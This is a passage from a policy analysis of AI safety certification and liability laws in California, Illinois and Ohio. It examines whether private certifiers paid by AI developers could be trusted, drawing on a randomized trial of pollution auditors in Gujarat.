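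Illinois's annual audits start in 2028. Developers who break the law face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and it creates no new right for individuals to sue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Unlike a safe harbor, the law presumably leaves an injured person's existing claims intact.

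OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's SB 315, according to the California Assembly privacy committee's July 2026 analysis of SB 813. The committee described the audits in the Illinois measure in some detail and mentioned no protection from lawsuits in return. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had gone further and called for compulsory third-party testing of powerful models. So at least two leading developers were willing to accept audits without the protection from lawsuits that SB 813 had offered.

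The same committee described a similar federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released as a discussion draft in June 2026. It would require large developers of advanced AI to hire a federally licensed IVO twice a year to check that they were complying with the act and had adequate safeguards. The committee again described government enforcement but no protection from lawsuits.

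These mandates do not replace everything in the 2025 scheme. The Illinois audits check whether a developer has complied with the law, including its own published plan for catastrophic risks. An MRO could also have tested whether a small company's medicines chatbot gives safe advice, which the Illinois audits would not do. Hadfield's point about timing also has some support. Four business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed AB 1405, the bill to register AI auditors. The committee quoted their letter, which called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". But Illinois allowed for this by delaying its audits until 2028, and a firm deadline gives new auditors more certain customers than a voluntary scheme does.

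A bill considered in Ohio, *H. B. No. 628*, would keep certification voluntary and give both developers and deployers a "rebuttable presumption against liability" much stronger than the one in SB 813's May draft. To overcome it, a plaintiff would have to prove misconduct from a fixed list, and prove that it caused the injury, by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. The list does not include ordinary carelessness, so a developer who kept every promise to the certifier could keep its protection even if it was careless in some way the certifier had not considered.

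In other respects the Ohio bill is more carefully drafted than California's March draft. Its protection covers only injuries from risks that the IVO was licensed to check and did check. Its list of misconduct includes recklessness, misleading the IVO, ignoring the IVO's instructions, and failing to tell it about newly identified risks. A company that never looked for new risks would have none to report, but under the bill IVOs are expected to require continuing monitoring.

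Fathom and Hadfield both testified for Ohio's House Bill 628 in March 2026, two months after McNerney removed the protection from SB 813. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* page lists three committee hearings that month and no vote. Trau reported on November 9 that lawmakers were unlikely to pass AI rules before their December deadline (*Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, 2026).

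The Ohio Legislative Service Commission, which estimates the cost of bills, expected the presumption to affect very few civil cases in the near term. If so, the protection would at first have weakened few injured people's claims, but it would also have given developers little reason to seek certification.

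## Could private certifiers be trusted to decide who gets the protection?

A certificate is good evidence of care only if careless developers have trouble getting one. Suppose half of the developers who apply are careful. If a strict certifier approves 90% of the careful ones and 10% of the careless ones, then 90% of the developers it certifies are careful. If a lenient certifier approves all of the careful ones and 80% of the careless ones, that figure falls to about 56%, only slightly higher than the 50% among all applicants. The 2025 drafts of SB 813 would have given both certifiers' certificates the same legal effect.

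### The race to the bottom

The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that MROs competing for business would be tempted to lower their standards. Developers would have chosen their own MRO and presumably paid it, so an MRO that often refused certificates could have lost clients to one that rarely did.

This problem is worse for a certificate that brings legal protection than for an ordinary safety seal. A seal loses its value to the companies that display it if customers learn that it is easy to get. But the complete defense in the March 2025 draft did not depend on the MRO's reputation, so a developer who only wanted the defense had no reason to choose a strict MRO. The May draft reduced this problem because jurors could have considered how much the certificate was worth once a plaintiff had introduced evidence of carelessness.

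Hadfield expected a race to the top instead. She told The Cognitive Revolution that the government would withdraw its approval from certifiers that fell short, and that certifiers would have a commercial interest in exposing rivals that exaggerated their results. The host asked about credit rating agencies, which he had seen fail before the mortgage crisis. Hadfield replied that the government had created demand for ratings but had protected the agencies from liability and hadn't checked how well they did their job.

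SB 813 provided for some government oversight, but the March draft may have repeated the mistake about liability. That draft let any defendant use the defense, so an MRO sued for approving a dangerous system could perhaps have relied on its own certificate. The May draft ruled this out by protecting only developers.

A race to the top also requires the government to know which certifiers get better results. Freedman gave the example of certified self-driving cars having fewer crashes. Crashes are easy to count and to compare with those of human drivers. As Freedman acknowledged, some other harms from AI have no incident reporting system. For those, the Attorney General would have had to judge MROs mainly by their methods and their own reports.

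### Evidence from pollution audits in India

Some of the best evidence on auditors paid by the firms they audit comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomized trial that the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator. Heavily polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost roughly 40,000. The low price suggests that auditors often skipped measurements.

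The trial covered 473 plants. About half stayed under the old system, and the researchers changed four things for the rest:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They had independent engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plants.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

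Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant met the pollution standard. The changes made auditors 80% less likely to do this. The result was similar among auditors who worked under both systems at once, so the improvement did not come from using more honest auditors. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

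The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. But on paper, the old system already required auditors to be recertified every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed them to lose their certification for inaccurate reports. These rules were evidently not enough while plants still chose and paid their auditors.

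Lenient AI certifiers might have been harder to catch than Gujarat's pollution auditors. A second laboratory can measure a plant's emissions again within days, but an MRO would have written its own safety standards, so it could have set lenient ones without reporting anything false. Someone who repeated its tests would have found nothing wrong. But MROs would have been fewer and more prominent than Gujarat's auditors, who worked for dozens of small firms, so they might have had more to lose from a scandal.

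### Gaps in the Attorney General's control

SB 813's main safeguard against lenient MROs was the Attorney General's power to designate them and revoke their designations. The March draft set no minimum for an MRO's independence from the AI industry. Each MRO would have audited its own board, resources and funding every year and reported the findings to the Attorney General.

The May amendments improved on this by requiring conflict-of-interest rules. At a minimum, MROs would have had to report on their directors and donors and be open about their income from certification. The Attorney General could have gone further, for instance by pooling fees as in Gujarat, but the amendments did not require it.

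CITED and its two allies objected that the grounds for revocation were too narrow. An MRO could keep its designation if its application was misleading but not "materially" so, if it broke its plan but not systematically, or if a system it certified caused harm that was not "significant". Some threshold is reasonable, since an MRO should not lose its designation over a minor error. The larger fault was that, as the Judiciary Committee noted, the bill provided no consequence other than revocation, however serious the misconduct. The Attorney General could have done little about a somewhat lax MRO between issuing a warning and revoking its designation.

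The three groups also read the bill as requiring the Attorney General to designate at least one MRO even if no applicant met the minimum requirements. This duty might have made revocation harder, because if there were only one MRO, revoking its designation would have left the state with none.

The Attorney General's ability to oversee MROs was also in doubt. Several groups told the committee that the office might lack the staff and technical knowledge to assess MROs' plans, and the bill did not explain how the office would monitor MROs beyond reading their self-audits and annual reports. The Senate Appropriations Committee described the cost of designating MROs as "unknown, potentially significant". Fees on MROs could have covered that cost, but there might have been few MROs to pay them.

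The three groups pointed out that a certified developer would keep the protection while the Attorney General was taking steps to revoke the MRO's designation. Under the March draft, the developer could have used its certificate as a complete defense against someone injured during that time.

### Fathom's conflict of interest

Fathom thought a handful of organizations could qualify as MROs, including itself. The CITED coalition questioned whether any other organization in the country could meet the requirements. A sponsor that hopes to be licensed under its own bill has an interest in both the bill's passage and the wording of the requirements. Fathom was open about this, and the committee did not accuse it of writing the rules to exclude rivals. But its interest gave legislators good reason not to rely on its view of how many certifiers the market could support.

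If Fathom was right, MROs would have competed less and so faced less pressure to be lenient. Some pressure would have remained because certification was voluntary, and even a single MRO would have needed terms that developers preferred to having no certificate. The Attorney General might also have hesitated to close one of only two or three MROs.

Freedman recognized part of this problem. He told The Cognitive Revolution that AI companies should not fund certifiers, and that the government should check whether a certifier could afford to refuse certificates. If a certifier needed to approve four out of five AI companies to survive, he said, it would find a way to do so. The test is sensible but hard to meet when there are only a few large developers. If an MRO earned most of its income from five clients, refusing one could have cost it a fifth of its budget.

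### Would a regulator punish every client?

Ball had a different answer to the race to the bottom, which was that all of a certifier's clients would lose their protection if the government revoked its license. In his example, Companies A and B both choose the most lenient certifier. Company B's models then cause a major harm, the certifier loses its license, and Company A loses its protection too. Both companies therefore have a reason to avoid a lax certifier. SB 813 might have worked the same way, since its protection required certification by an MRO, and a body that lost its designation would no longer have been an MRO.

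The threat of revocation works only if developers think the government will carry it out. Suppose protection is worth $10 million a year to a developer, and a lenient certifier saves it $1 million a year in precautions. If the developer would lose one year of protection after a revocation, it will avoid the lenient certifier only when it thinks the chance of revocation is above 10% a year.

That chance might well be lower. Ball called revocation a "blunt instrument" and intended it only for serious misconduct. If a certifier had many clients, the government would punish many careful companies along with the careless one, and more companies would lobby against revocation. A lenient certifier that attracted most of the industry might therefore be the safest choice for a developer. In Gujarat, the regulator already had a penalty close to Ball's, since it could cancel an inaccurate auditor's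 reports for other plants, yet false reports were common.

The government could instead require certifiers to post capital, which they would forfeit if they were negligent. This seems more practical, because the government could take part of the money for a moderate failure without affecting any developer's protection. But a deposit large enough to matter might exclude nonprofits and leave even fewer certifiers. If developers supplied the capital, certifiers would be less independent. The government would still have to discover the negligence, which required repeat measurements in Gujarat.

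### Why industry groups opposed the bill

The objections above came mostly from people who thought MROs would be too close to the AI industry. Two business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, had the opposite concern and complained to the Judiciary Committee that SB 813 kept industry out of MROs. TechNet warned that "overly academic" approaches would emphasize public disclosures and neglect companies' internal testing.

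Many of the people who know how to test advanced AI work for its developers, and Ball expected certifiers to hire some of them. He suggested making these hires sell their financial interests, limiting their share of the staff, and keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards. These measures would let certifiers use industry knowledge without giving developers control.

The Chamber also objected that the bill did not define terms such as "significant harm" or specify what an incident report had to contain. This vagueness made the protection less valuable, because a developer could not predict what it would have to do to earn a certificate or how easily its MRO might lose its designation. The Chamber wanted a state body with more technical expertise than the Attorney General's office to approve MROs.

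TechNet preferred to rely on existing standards bodies, such as ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and its U.S. member, the American National Standards Institute. It noted that California's air quality and motor vehicle agencies already worked with them. For a company that sells AI worldwide, one international standard is cheaper to meet than a separate one in each state. A well-known standard would also have made it harder for MROs to compete by being lenient, though developers would have had more say in writing it.

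The Senate floor analysis of January 2026 reproduces TechNet's later complaint that the bill lacked incentives. The complaint was accurate, but TechNet had not supported the bill when it included the incentive. TechNet preferred national and international standards in both years, which suggests that it cared more about those standards than about protection from lawsuits.

The Chamber, TechNet and two other business groups opposed the auditor registry in AB 1405, but their letter argued that auditors should face "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence. The Assembly privacy committee concluded that the main obstacle to requiring audits was the lack of rules on who could perform them and how to keep auditors independent and competent.

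### The rule California enacted

The enacted law lets developers and deployers pay the IVOs that assess them. According to the text on GovBuddy, an IVO may charge "reasonable market rates" but may not agree to payment that depends on the result. It must also be free of the assessed company's control and report each year any funding changes that affect its independence.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, trial | SB 813, May 2025 | SB 813, enacted |
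|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer | The company being assessed |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | Presumably the developer | The company being assessed |
| Limits on fees | None that worked | Flat rate, then higher pay for accuracy | Left to the Attorney General | Fee can't depend on the result |
| Independent rechecks | None routinely | 20% of readings | None required | None required |

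The ban on result-based fees stops a company from paying only for a favorable report. It doesn't stop an IVO from being lenient in the hope that the company will hire it again. Market rates don't ensure careful work either, since the market rate in Gujarat was too low to pay for a proper audit. According to the Assembly privacy committee, Anthropic proposed a stronger approach in June 2026, with government or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend financially on any one developer.

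The enacted law has better rules for disciplining IVOs than the 2025 drafts did. The Government Operations Agency must develop procedures for suspending an IVO as well as for ending its designation, and must consider conflicts of interest, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity. The stakes are also lower because an audit is only evidence, and a plaintiff can tell the jury who paid for it. But an audit used in court need not come from an IVO, so these rules may not cover the firm that produced it.

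Five days before the final vote, the Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected that the bill set few minimum qualifications for IVOs. An applicant would not need a record of successful audits, recognized accreditation or independently validated methods. The group warned that state designation could nevertheless give an IVO credibility with customers and courts. The criticism is fair, although the agency can still add such requirements before its 2028 deadline.

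The alliance also thought it too early to designate IVOs, because California had not yet decided which uses of AI needed outside checks. It preferred that companies run their own risk management programs and impact assessments. These may be useful, but they don't solve the problem of independence, since a company that assesses itself has an even stronger interest in the result than an auditor it pays.
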